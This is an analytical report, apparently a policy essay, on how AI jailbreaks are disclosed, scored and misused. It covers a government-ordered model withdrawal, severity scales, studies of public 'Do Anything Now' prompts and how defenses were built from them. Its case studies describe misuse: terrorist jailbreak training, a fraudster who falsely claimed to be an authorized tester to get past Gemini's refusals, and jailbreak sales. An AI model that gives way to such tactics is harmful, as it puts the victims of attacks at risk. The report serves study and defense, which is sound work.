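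At launch, Anthropic had already required customers to let it keep their data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks, and it admitted that this hurt its relationships with them. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an alternative introduced in September that combines automated monitoring for misuse with no data retention. This gives customers more privacy, but staff have less to study when someone discovers a new jailbreak technique because the conversations aren't stored.

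### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft of the severity scale it was developing with its industry partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

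- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output that matches or greatly speeds up the work of experts. If the model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones, the score is lower.
- Breadth is how many targets and types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
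- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total gives a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it because the jailbreak has already exposed something severe, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

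Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on this axis ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been critical. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

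If Anthropic's comparison of models was right, Amazon's jailbreak would also score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. The scale therefore incorporates Anthropic's position in its dispute with the government. It measures what an attacker gains, but officials were also worried about how easily the safeguards had failed.

Measuring a jailbreak's gain against other available tools is sensible for one jailbreak at a time, but it can understate the risk across an industry. Suppose five companies release equally capable models, and each has a jailbreak that helps with the same kind of attack. Each company can say its own jailbreak adds nothing, because attackers could use one of the other four models. All five jailbreaks could score zero, although together they have given attackers a new ability. The assessor could avoid this by comparing each jailbreak with what attackers could do if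 every company fixed its own.

### Who should do the scoring

CNAS proposed its own four criteria on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's, as the table shows.

| What is being judged | Anthropic's scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request the technique works on | Breadth | Universality |
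| How much effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| How easily others can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works for single answers or long tasks | No separate criterion | Depth |
| Who assigns the score | The developer | CAISI and the National Security Agency |

Depth is a useful addition because a model that answers one question about hacking is much less dangerous than one that carries out a whole attack. CNAS's criteria also apply to any subject, while Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity.

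The biggest difference is that under CNAS's plan, the government would score jailbreaks rather than the company. The rule against lowering a CJS score stops a company from quietly downgrading an awkward finding, but the company also chooses the scores that set the minimum. Under CNAS's plan, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models, and then judge the severity and decide what could safely be made public. The government would then match its response to the risk, from asking for a patch, through limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access.

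In June, this process might have led to the comparison with weaker models before the order instead of after it. CNAS does not claim that a standing process would make the government's decisions, and officials could still ignore its results. The NSA may also have its own interests, since it uses software flaws for spying. Mowshowitz mentions a theory that the government does not want the public to have AI that easily fixes such flaws, though he does not believe it.

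A panel of outside experts could score jailbreaks with less of a conflict of interest than either a company or a spy agency, but its members would need access to the models and to dangerous findings. The industry has so far stayed closer to Anthropic's approach. The Frontier Model Forum, which proposed a severity scale in November, is the developers' own organization.

### How the government treated GPT-5.6

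On June 26, OpenAI gave its next models, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and delayed the public release at the government's request. Officials cleared a wider release on July 8, and it took place the next day, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research.

GPT-5.6 stayed on sale even though the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in it. *Policy Pulse* calls these jailbreaks arguably worse than Amazon's finding, because they let the model develop exploits by itself.

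One reason for treating the two cases differently is that the institute found its jailbreaks early enough for OpenAI to have a chance to respond before the public release. Another is that officials had said they did not consider other companies' models as dangerous as Mythos. Politics may also have played a part. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security concerns were really behind the order. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

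A company comparing the two cases would conclude that it should give the government early access and find its jailbreaks before launch. It would learn much less about how severe a jailbreak has to be before officials act. Neither developer was happy with this. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI said the early-access process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer.

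The rules were still unclear in autumn 2026. The executive order required officials to use a classified process to set, by August 1, the threshold for which models it covers. Lawfare's October 2026 article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" described the arrangement as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information's November 2026 article "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" reported that officials would not publish details of the framework.

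### Whether companies want to hear more

Anthropic became more eager for reports of cyberattack jailbreaks. On the day the government lifted the controls, the company announced the HackerOne channel that accepts such reports on Fable 5 without an NDA. It also announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The timing supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that outside pressure made this channel more open than the biology bounty.

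Anthropic also promised to quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly says that the company agreed to look for security risks proactively and to report malicious activity.

These promises change what a company gains from hearing about a jailbreak. Let g be the chance that someone else takes the jailbreak to the government before the company has fixed it, and w the chance that officials respond to an unpatched jailbreak by ordering the model withdrawn. A company that never hears about the jailbreak then faces a risk of g × w. If it does hear, it patches the jailbreak and tells the government, and officials order a withdrawal anyway with probability v. Hearing about the jailbreak lowers the risk if:

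v < g × w

As an invented example, let g be 20% and w be 50%. A company that doesn't hear about the jailbreak then has a 10% risk of an order, so it is better off hearing about it if officials would withdraw a patched model less than 10% of the time. They seem likely to stay below that rate, since Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. But if the company can't patch the jailbreak and still has to tell the government, v rises to 50%, five times the risk if it hadn't heard. Like the threat of a lawsuit, the threat of withdrawal therefore mainly discourages companies from learning about jailbreaks they can't fix.

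A company could also avoid notifying the government by deciding that a jailbreak is not significant. Letting the company assign the score makes less sense as the consequences of a high score become more severe.

Some readers of Mowshowitz's post expected AI developers to become more secretive in general. One argued that the safest course for a developer was now to build capable models quietly and avoid the government's attention. Another replied that developers had always had this reason to hide and had chosen to be visible anyway. A company that needs customers and investors can't hide its best model for long, but it can say less about the model's weaknesses. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked, even though he considers the request baseless, to establish that companies comply first and argue later. A temporary shutdown would have cost Anthropic some revenue,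 but it might have avoided an order that also took Mythos 5 away from defenders.

### Whether finders want to tell

On July 24, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to publish it for fear of causing more bans. Outsiders can't check a withheld technique, so the claim may be exaggerated. If it is true, the decision kept a dangerous prompt away from criminals. But if Pliny also kept it from the developer, the weakness remained for others to discover.

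Pliny is unusual, but the worry would make sense for many finders. People who test a model in their spare time often like using it, and their colleagues may depend on it. Before June, the worst likely result of a report was that the company would ignore it or ban the finder's account. Now a finder has to consider that a minor discovery might lead to hundreds of millions of people losing access to the model. Because Anthropic has promised to pass significant jailbreaks to the government, even a confidential report could have this effect.

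The withdrawal might make other people who find jailbreaks more eager to report them to officials. Anyone who wants a model withdrawn, whether because they worry about its dangers or because they sell a competing one, now knows that calling officials can work. Axios did not name the other companies that called the administration in June, so their motives are unknown. Reports meant to get a model withdrawn would tend to be exaggerated, and officials would need a way to check them quickly.

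The evidence so far suggests that the order did more to make Anthropic receptive to reports than to silence people who find jailbreaks. Anthropic changed its policies within weeks, and Pliny is the only person known to have held back because of the order. But silence is harder to observe than a new reporting channel, because people who keep quiet usually don't announce it. The effect on companies also seems narrow, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

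A clear rule could keep most of the pressure on companies while worrying people who find jailbreaks less. For example, officials could promise not to consider withdrawing a model until the company has had a few days to patch a reported jailbreak, except in the most severe cases. Then reporting a jailbreak like Amazon's would normally lead to a new classifier that annoys some programmers, but the model would stay online.

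## What has uninvited public jailbreaking contributed to safety?

Pliny is the best known of many people who jailbreak models uninvited and post the results publicly. Researchers have used jailbreaks like these to train and test defenses, and companies have patched some of them. It is harder to tell how much of this progress companies would have made anyway.

### Who posts jailbreaks, and why

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users shared screenshots on Twitter and Reddit of answers the model was supposed to withhold. "Do Anything Now" prompts spread on Reddit and in Discord chat groups. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that one Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months.

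For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in this period. They first approached the most active participants in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included academics, an artist, employees of Microsoft and Google, and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Many also worried about what the technology might do if nobody tested it openly. Others wanted attention on social media or hoped to be hired. Only one recalled being criticized for publicizing jailbreaks, and only once.

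The interviews explain why people post jailbreaks but not how common each motive is. The researchers deliberately sought people who shared their work openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. In a later survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 14.2% of roughly 900 chatbot users had tried jailbreaking to explore a chatbot's limits, 13.4% for entertainment and 13.2% to get specific information. Someone who only wants the information has little reason to post the technique, so public forums probably overrepresent people who do it for fun or recognition.

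Pliny turned the hobby into a public campaign. By 2024 Pliny had jailbroken models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and started a Discord group where others could compare techniques. Pliny also keeps a public collection of jailbreak prompts. Global Village Space's *Inside the world of LLM jailbreaking*, which retells an interview with VentureBeat, says that Pliny disliked being told what not to do. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer, listened to another interview and came away asking whether safeguards censor users as well as the AI itself. Someone who thinks they do may post jailbreaks to free the model rather than to help its developer, but the developer can still learn from the posts.

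### The prompts of 2023

Shen and colleagues did the largest early study of posted jailbreaks. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by at least 803 accounts. Almost four fifths of those accounts posted only one, but 28 kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The most prolific account shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

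The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similarly worded prompts. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones averaged 208 days and spread across seven sources. Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. One cluster took more than three months to leave Discord, apparently because its users had asked one another not to attract attention by sharing it more widely. The study could therefore have missed jailbreaks that people kept within small groups.

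Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 larger clusters. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, and asked every question five times. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-3.5 answered. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
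|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model answered many questions without a jailbreak because the restricted subjects included legal advice and political lobbying, which it seldom refused to discuss. Jailbreaks had a clearer effect on questions about illegal activity. The March version answered 5.3% of these without a jailbreak and 51.7% with one.

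Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked on the latest model for that whole time. Comparing the March, June and November versions gives a better idea of how long jailbreaks lasted. The prompts were about as effective in June as in March, but most had stopped working by November. OpenAI therefore took between three and eight months to deal with the popular ones.

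These results are now out of date. A company can retrain a classifier in hours, and the leading developers use separate classifiers to screen for the most dangerous subjects. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested 198 prompts from similar forums on nine commercial models and reported a success rate of 2.0%. That rate isn't comparable with the 2023 figures because it averages the results of altering every prompt in 71 ways, and many of the alterations may have spoiled a prompt that worked.

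FAR.AI's 2026 comparison is better evidence of progress, because FAR.AI used mostly public techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The same techniques still worked well against Grok 4.5.

### From posts to defenses

Developers were already learning from public posts in 2022. Inie and colleagues describe a few enthusiasts whose accounts and collections became a resource for developers, who urgently needed people to attack their models. One professional red-teamer recalled starting with academic methods and then going back to "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". Anthropic still uses its bounty program to seek reports of jailbreaks that are already circulating.

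Some publicly posted jailbreaks led to specific fixes. In 2024 Pliny published a prompt that got GPT-4o to write explicit lyrics and attempt diagnoses from X-rays, and anyone could copy the prompt until OpenAI patched the jailbreak, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*.

The November 2023 change to GPT-3.5 was probably also a response to public prompts. When Shen and colleagues attached the old jailbreaks to a harmless question, "What is 1+1?", the new version refused to answer. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak itself, regardless of the question.

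The best-documented use of uninvited jailbreaks is in making training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took 16,854 harmful prompts from two large public collections of chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to attack anything. GPT-4 identified the tactics in each prompt, and software grouped them into 5,688 distinct kinds. The researchers then had language models apply random combinations of these tactics to new harmful requests. They also wrote harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so that a model would not learn to refuse everything unusual. The resulting public dataset contains 262,000 examples.

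One study trained small open models on different mixtures of data and tested them on "Do Anything Now" prompts. All the models except the one in the table's first row started from the same general training data, with the refusals removed.

| Training data | Success of "Do Anything Now" prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original general data, with its refusals | 49.7% | 1.6% |
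| Plus older public safety data | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| Plus the new dataset | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plus only the harmful half of the new dataset | 36.7% | 54.4% |

The older safety data included "Do Anything Now" prompts but protected against them less well than the new dataset did. Variety may therefore matter more than including the attack itself, although the researchers think the older data also suffered from poor example answers. Training on jailbreaks alone made the model in the last row refuse more than half of the harmless lookalikes.

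Piet and colleagues reused posted jailbreaks directly, building their dataset partly from Shen and colleagues' collection. Besides the detector that retrained itself weekly, they built a system for finding new jailbreaks. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it came with, attaches the jailbreak to other harmful requests and checks whether a model answers them. The system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, far more than the retrained detector at the same false-positive rate, but it caught some unfamiliar kinds that the detector had missed.

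A company could run the same kind of check on its own logs. When someone jailbreaks a hosted model, the developer has the prompt even if the person never posts it, as long as it keeps the conversation and recognizes the jailbreak. A public post makes the jailbreak easier to notice, but the post is more valuable to people without the logs, such as academics and developers of other models with the same weakness.

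### Keeping companies honest

Companies usually evaluate their own safeguards, and bounty participants sign agreements not to reveal what they find. If nobody else published results, customers and lawmakers would hear mostly favorable ones. Anyone with an account can post a jailbreak without the company's permission, and others can repeat it while it still works. Supporters of public jailbreaking argue that this discourages companies from overstating how well their safeguards work.

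One person Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted to stop people believing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had the company's models under control, and hoped to show that against a clever opponent "these things will break down immediately". That was a fair description in early 2023, and the public learned it from users' screenshots sooner than from the companies.

Publicity may also get a response when private messages fail. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to five organizations, including OpenAI, but only LMSYS, a research group, had acknowledged the findings by the time they submitted their paper. This doesn't prove that a public post would have worked better, because a company can fix a problem without replying. Still, ignoring an email damages a company's reputation less than ignoring a demonstration that thousands of people have seen.

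Public criticism can also make a company's claims more precise. After the government acted on Amazon's report about Fable 5, Anthropic called the technique potentially narrow and maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Willison noticed how much depended on the word "universal" and asked whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of automated attacks, which an outsider knew to ask about only because researchers had published them in 2023. He thought Anthropic's newer classifiers looked relevant.

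But a public demonstration can also mislead. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that the restriction on cyberattacks had been bypassed, while Anthropic maintained that its core safeguards had held. A screenshot of one success looks the same whether the prompt worked once in 200 attempts or every time. Although public posts can disprove a claim that a model is unbreakable, they can't show which of two models is harder to break.

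Independent testers such as FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute do this better, because they count their attempts and grade the severity of what they find. Their work has made public jailbreakers less necessary for accountability than in 2023. Yet the institute depends on developers for its deepest access, and independent testers can examine only a few models thoroughly. Uninvited jailbreakers remain a useful check because companies can't refuse their testing or edit their findings.

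### Spectacle and severity

Several of Inie and colleagues' interviewees questioned whether the outputs that got the most attention were the most harmful. One interviewee had gone viral by getting ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. In Shen and colleagues' tests, jailbroken models were most likely to answer questions about political lobbying, legal opinions and pornography, subjects that are unlikely to worry national security officials.

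Gasmi and colleagues scored their 198 prompts from 0 to 100 for risk, and none scored above 47. They conclude that severe threats are rare in public forums. The scoring makes this conclusion less impressive than it seems. Potential harm, sophistication and popularity each count for a third of the total, with a weight of 0.33. A prompt with the maximum for harm and sophistication that nobody had shared would score:

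0.33 × 100 + 0.33 × 100 + 0.33 × 0 = 66

The scale's high-risk category begins at 67, and an unshared jailbreak cannot score that high, however dangerous it is. People with severe jailbreaks may also keep them private, report them or sell them.

A trivial demonstration can reveal a serious weakness if the same safeguard protects against both trivial and serious harm. This was largely the case in 2023, when developers relied heavily on training models to refuse. Shen and colleagues tested the March version of GPT-3.5 on 13 subjects, from hate speech to malware, and for each subject at least one prompt worked more than 99% of the time. Companies now protect the most dangerous subjects with separate classifiers, so a jailbreak that produces rude lyrics is weak evidence that the model would help with a nerve agent. The complaint about spectacle has therefore become more convincing as safeguards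 have improved.

### Old prompts and false confidence

A company that tests a new model on well-known old jailbreaks may overestimate the model's safety. The November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 blocked the familiar wording of popular jailbreaks much more thoroughly than the techniques behind them. The updated model answered 10.3% of questions when the jailbreaks were used as posted. When Shen and colleagues reworded them, the average rose to between 27% and 39%, depending on the rewording method, and the best reworded prompt succeeded 86% of the time.

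Collections of old prompts are also incomplete, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. Shen and colleagues tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller clusters on the same version. These worked 16.2% of the time on average, more often than the popular ones, and three still had success rates above 80%. OpenAI had probably seen fewer of the obscure prompts.

This objection is strong against using old jailbreaks as a safety test but weak against using them as training material, since a developer can generate new variants from each old prompt. Resisting old prompts is only a minimum check, though a model that fails it clearly has a problem.

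### Would paid experts have found the same things?

In late 2022, there was hardly anyone companies could pay to look for jailbreaks. Inie and colleagues note that formal red teams for language models barely existed, and the few professionals learned from hobbyists. Some of the hobbyists were themselves experts, such as security testers and machine learning engineers, working in their spare time.

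By 2026 the balance had shifted towards permanent expert teams and automated searches. Most of the hobbyists interviewed in 2022 spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. People working at that pace probably find little in a well-defended model that a permanent team would miss.

Training matters less than one might expect, though. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people with different backgrounds tried to write jailbreaks. As Inie and colleagues summarize the results, people without computing expertise could do it effectively, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

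Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian argue in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) that ordinary users' jailbreaks have reached a limit in complexity. They examined collections containing 2.2 million conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal chats, by measures such as vocabulary, predictability and readability. They worry more that academics might publish sophisticated attacks that ordinary people could copy.

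The study is weak evidence about skilled jailbreakers. It counts a jailbreak as successful when software rates both the user's message and the model's reply as toxic. An exchange of insults would qualify, while a calm conversation about making a nerve agent might not. A jailbreak written in simple language can also contain a new idea.

*WildTeaming at Scale* reports more favorable results for ordinary users. Their prompts contained 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 4.7 or fewer for prompts from three automated attack methods, and included tactics that researchers had not systematically documented. Automated methods have improved greatly since 2024, so this advantage may have shrunk.

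Paid programs also miss some people. Pliny turned down a public challenge from Anthropic, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, and helps lead BT6, a collective of 28 hackers who favor radical transparency. Missing a few such people could matter, since individuals produced several of the most widely effective attacks in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest. Small developers may have no expert red team, but they can use public jailbreaks as free tests.

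### Evidence that would help

Companies could do the most to settle whether experts find jailbreak techniques before the public does. For each technique that appears in public, a company could check whether its own staff or contractors had recorded it before the date it was posted. Without comparing dates, experts who read the forums would get credit for other people's discoveries.

The overlap would also give a rough idea of how many techniques nobody has found. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose that experts find E techniques, the public independently finds P, and B appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

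N = E × P / B

In a hypothetical case, experts find 80 techniques and the public finds 50. If 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100, and the public has contributed 10 that the experts missed. If only 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 400, the public has contributed 40 new techniques, and about 280 remain undiscovered. Easy techniques are likely to be on both lists, so the real total would probably be higher than the estimate. The company would also have to decide when two similar prompts count as the same technique.

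A company could measure the value of public jailbreaks more directly by training one classifier with them and another without them, then comparing how well the two stop later attacks at the same false-positive rate. If both did equally well, the public jailbreaks would have added little to what the company already knew.

Experts could test the complaint about spectacle by grading a random sample of jailbreak posts for severity without seeing how popular each post was. A weak correlation between severity and popularity would suggest that companies should search obscure posts as carefully as viral ones.

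Accountability is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the exaggerated claims that companies decided not to make. Researchers could at least test whether publicity speeds up fixes by collecting harmless jailbreaks, such as ones that only make a model swear, and randomly choosing which to post and which to report privately. If companies fixed the posted ones faster and also blocked reworded versions, publicity would be improving safeguards. A fix that blocked only the exact posted prompts would mainly make the model look safer.

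## Have published jailbreaks helped people do harm?

Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show that criminals and terrorists have used jailbreaks. Publishing jailbreaks contributed to the harm in these cases only if the people involved took their jailbreaks from public posts and would have done less harm without those posts. The evidence for these two conditions is much weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals to show that misuse has begun, but they don't trace either case to a public post.

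Much misuse of AI doesn't require a jailbreak. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a network of dating apps whose AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks while posing as human. The operator's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, so Claude had little reason to refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ChatGPT accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, that were used to work on malware and tools for stealing passwords. Its summary of the case doesn't mention a jailbreak. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes a criminal developed a zero-day exploit with AI and planned to use it on many targets. Such cases count as jailbreaks only if the model's safeguards were meant to prevent the help it gave.

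### Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They told her that both main factions had used chatbots to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and improve explosives, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. When a chatbot refused a request, trained members found a way past the safeguards, asked outside contacts for help or switched accounts.

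Boko Haram learned to jailbreak from foreign operatives who visited its camps between 2023 and 2025, according to Chow (2026), *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*. The operatives taught selected commanders, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The laptops they used had VPN and encryption software. Islamic State has reportedly offered jailbreak training since 2023, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Neither account covers where the trainers got their techniques. "Do Anything Now" prompts were easy to find on Reddit in 2023, so the trainers may have started with those, but they could also have developed or bought their own.

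Former Boko Haram members described more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks. One said the group had lost 60 of 200 fighters in an attack, then learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. Commanders also asked how to get past the trenches around military bases, according to ADF Magazine. But Juelich did not measure how much AI helped, and she does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. The group was bombing and raiding long before chatbots existed. Some of its members' questions were general enough that a chatbot might have answered them without a jailbreak.

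The interviews also concern older models. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, though HSToday dates some of the training to 2025. Juelich did not assess whether the same tactics would work against the latest safeguards.

Her findings do show that organized groups can spread jailbreaks without public posts, such as through a trainer's visit to a camp. She thinks knowledge of AI is moving between armed groups by the same routes as weapons skills and drone tactics.

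### Russian-speaking cybercriminals

In May 2026 the security company Trend Micro discovered the exposed files of a Russian-speaking fraudster it calls "bandcampro", who posed on Telegram as a patriotic American veteran. He got Google's Gemini to drop many of its refusals by falsely claiming to be an authorized security tester. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* reports that he cracked the passwords of 29 website administrators, got into at least one company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet. Its *Six Minutes to Compromise*, which analyzes 200 logs of his sessions with Gemini, reports that he also controlled eight computers at a dental clinic.

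Trend Micro does not name a public source for his jailbreak. He may not have needed one, since pretending to have permission is an obvious thing to try.

Gemini clearly saved him a lot of work. It produced 89% of the text in the logs and moved his control server to a new machine in six minutes. Trend Micro says that running such an operation used to require years of specialized experience, but also that an experienced developer could have written the code within a day. AI therefore greatly expanded what he could do, though it would have added little for a skilled criminal.

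The jailbreak accounts for only part of that difference, because Gemini also writes social media posts, sets up servers and fixes code for honest customers. The jailbreak mattered more for tasks such as guessing victims' passwords and searching the clinic's computers.

In the logs, Bandcampro also asked Gemini for a program that would spread itself across a network. Gemini refused, and he gave up and moved on to other tasks. He could have tried another model later, but the refusal at least delayed him. His profits also seem to have been small, since Trend Micro found that his cryptocurrency scheme ended before it earned meaningful returns.

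In March 2026, another Russian-speaking criminal, calling himself Trim, used a cybercrime forum to post six techniques for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards, according to Cato Networks (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports that by June 21 he was selling a hacking tool built on them. Trim did publish his jailbreaks, but he wrote them for other criminals, and no disclosure policy for well-meaning researchers would have stopped him.

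Trim later said he was also using a modified version of a leaked Fable system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. This is the closest of these cases to a criminal reusing something that others had exposed, though a system prompt isn't a jailbreak. The leak may also have come from criminals. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking forum member who claimed on June 10, a day after Fable 5's release, to have extracted its system prompt. Both men may have been exaggerating to impress customers or rivals.

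Criminals probably use public jailbreaks, since they use other public material. Anthropic found several groups using hacking software that anyone can download. One attacker linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters apparently collected bug bounty reports to study targets. The attacker also claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they were extorting.

AI companies could test this directly with their logs. For each account it bans for serious misuse, a company could check whether the prompts closely match an already public jailbreak, then publish the totals. Some matches would be coincidences, and some criminals would have copied a public prompt from a private forum without knowing its origin. The totals would still be far better evidence than a handful of case studies.

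### The underground market

Jailbreaks are also for sale. The security company Group-IB counted 251 posts on dark web forums in the first nine months of 2025 that asked for jailbreaks or offered them for sale, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. That is about 28 posts a month, roughly two and a half times the 2024 rate. The count doesn't show how many jailbreaks were sold, and one seller may advertise many times. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) draws on more than 7,400 posts from underground forums and Telegram channels, but these cover AI models and tools in general. Jailbreaking is only one of the topics, so the size of the sample is little evidence of how large the trade in jailbreaks is.

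One service Group-IB found, BRUTUS, sells reusable jailbreaks for several well-known models by subscription. A subscription makes sense if companies keep patching jailbreaks and buyers need new ones. It also suggests that free public jailbreaks don't meet every criminal's needs, either because they stop working too soon or because buyers lack the skill to adapt them.

Little information about prices is public. Trim said he paid a reseller on Telegram $4 for a Claude API key, a code that gives software access to the model. The $4 covered only access, so he still had to get past the safeguards.

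Some sellers misrepresent their products. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a toolkit advertised as custom-built offensive AI that actually used stolen API keys to run on public models, including Gemini. Anthropic found a group selling cheap access to Claude that secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their account credentials. Sellers' advertisements are therefore better evidence of what criminals want than of whether the products work.

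Other sellers avoid jailbreaks by using "uncensored" models, which don't have refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for the names of such models and collected 16,106 listings. Filtering and manual checks left 32 relevant listings, which mentioned 61 uncensored models. About 20 promoted applications built on these models, for purposes such as writing malicious code. In the others, skilled users explained how to run an uncensored model on one's own computer. Searching by name would have missed sellers who kept their model's name secret.

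### What attackers can use instead

Someone who can't find a working jailbreak has other options, none of which is a perfect substitute.

| Option | Does it avoid refusals? | Does it give access to the most capable models? | How can a company stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published jailbreak | Until the company patches it | Yes, if it works on them | By patching it |
| An open-weight model with its refusals removed | Yes | No | It can't, once people have downloaded the model |
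| Stolen or resold access | No | Often | By canceling the key or account |
| A false claim of authorization | Sometimes | Only if their safeguards accept it | By verifying identities |

For ordinary misuse, open-weight models are the best substitute for hosted ones. An actor in Mali used Claude to help build a national surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Banning the account disrupted further development, but Anthropic could not switch the system off.

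Unlike a jailbreak, stolen access mainly hides who is using the model and makes someone else pay. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked political organizations for a month using only stolen Claude keys, and bandcampro had 73 Gemini keys that were probably stolen. However, a stolen key doesn't turn off the classifiers, and the most restricted models are harder to reach. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

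A simple calculation shows why these alternatives matter for publication. Let n be the number of attackers who use a published jailbreak and would not have found one otherwise. Each does an average of J in damage with the jailbreak and would have done A with the best alternative. Publication then adds:

n × (J − A)

A count of criminals using public jailbreaks would not be enough to settle the argument, because the harm that publication adds depends on what each criminal could have done without the jailbreak. To use invented figures, suppose that 1,000 scammers copy a jailbreak to write fraudulent emails, and each does $10,000 of damage instead of the $9,900 an open-weight model would have allowed. The scammers do $10 million of damage in total, but publication adds only $100,000 of it. If a single attacker uses a public jailbreak for a $10 million cyberattack that only the best closed models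 could have carried out, publication adds the full $10 million.

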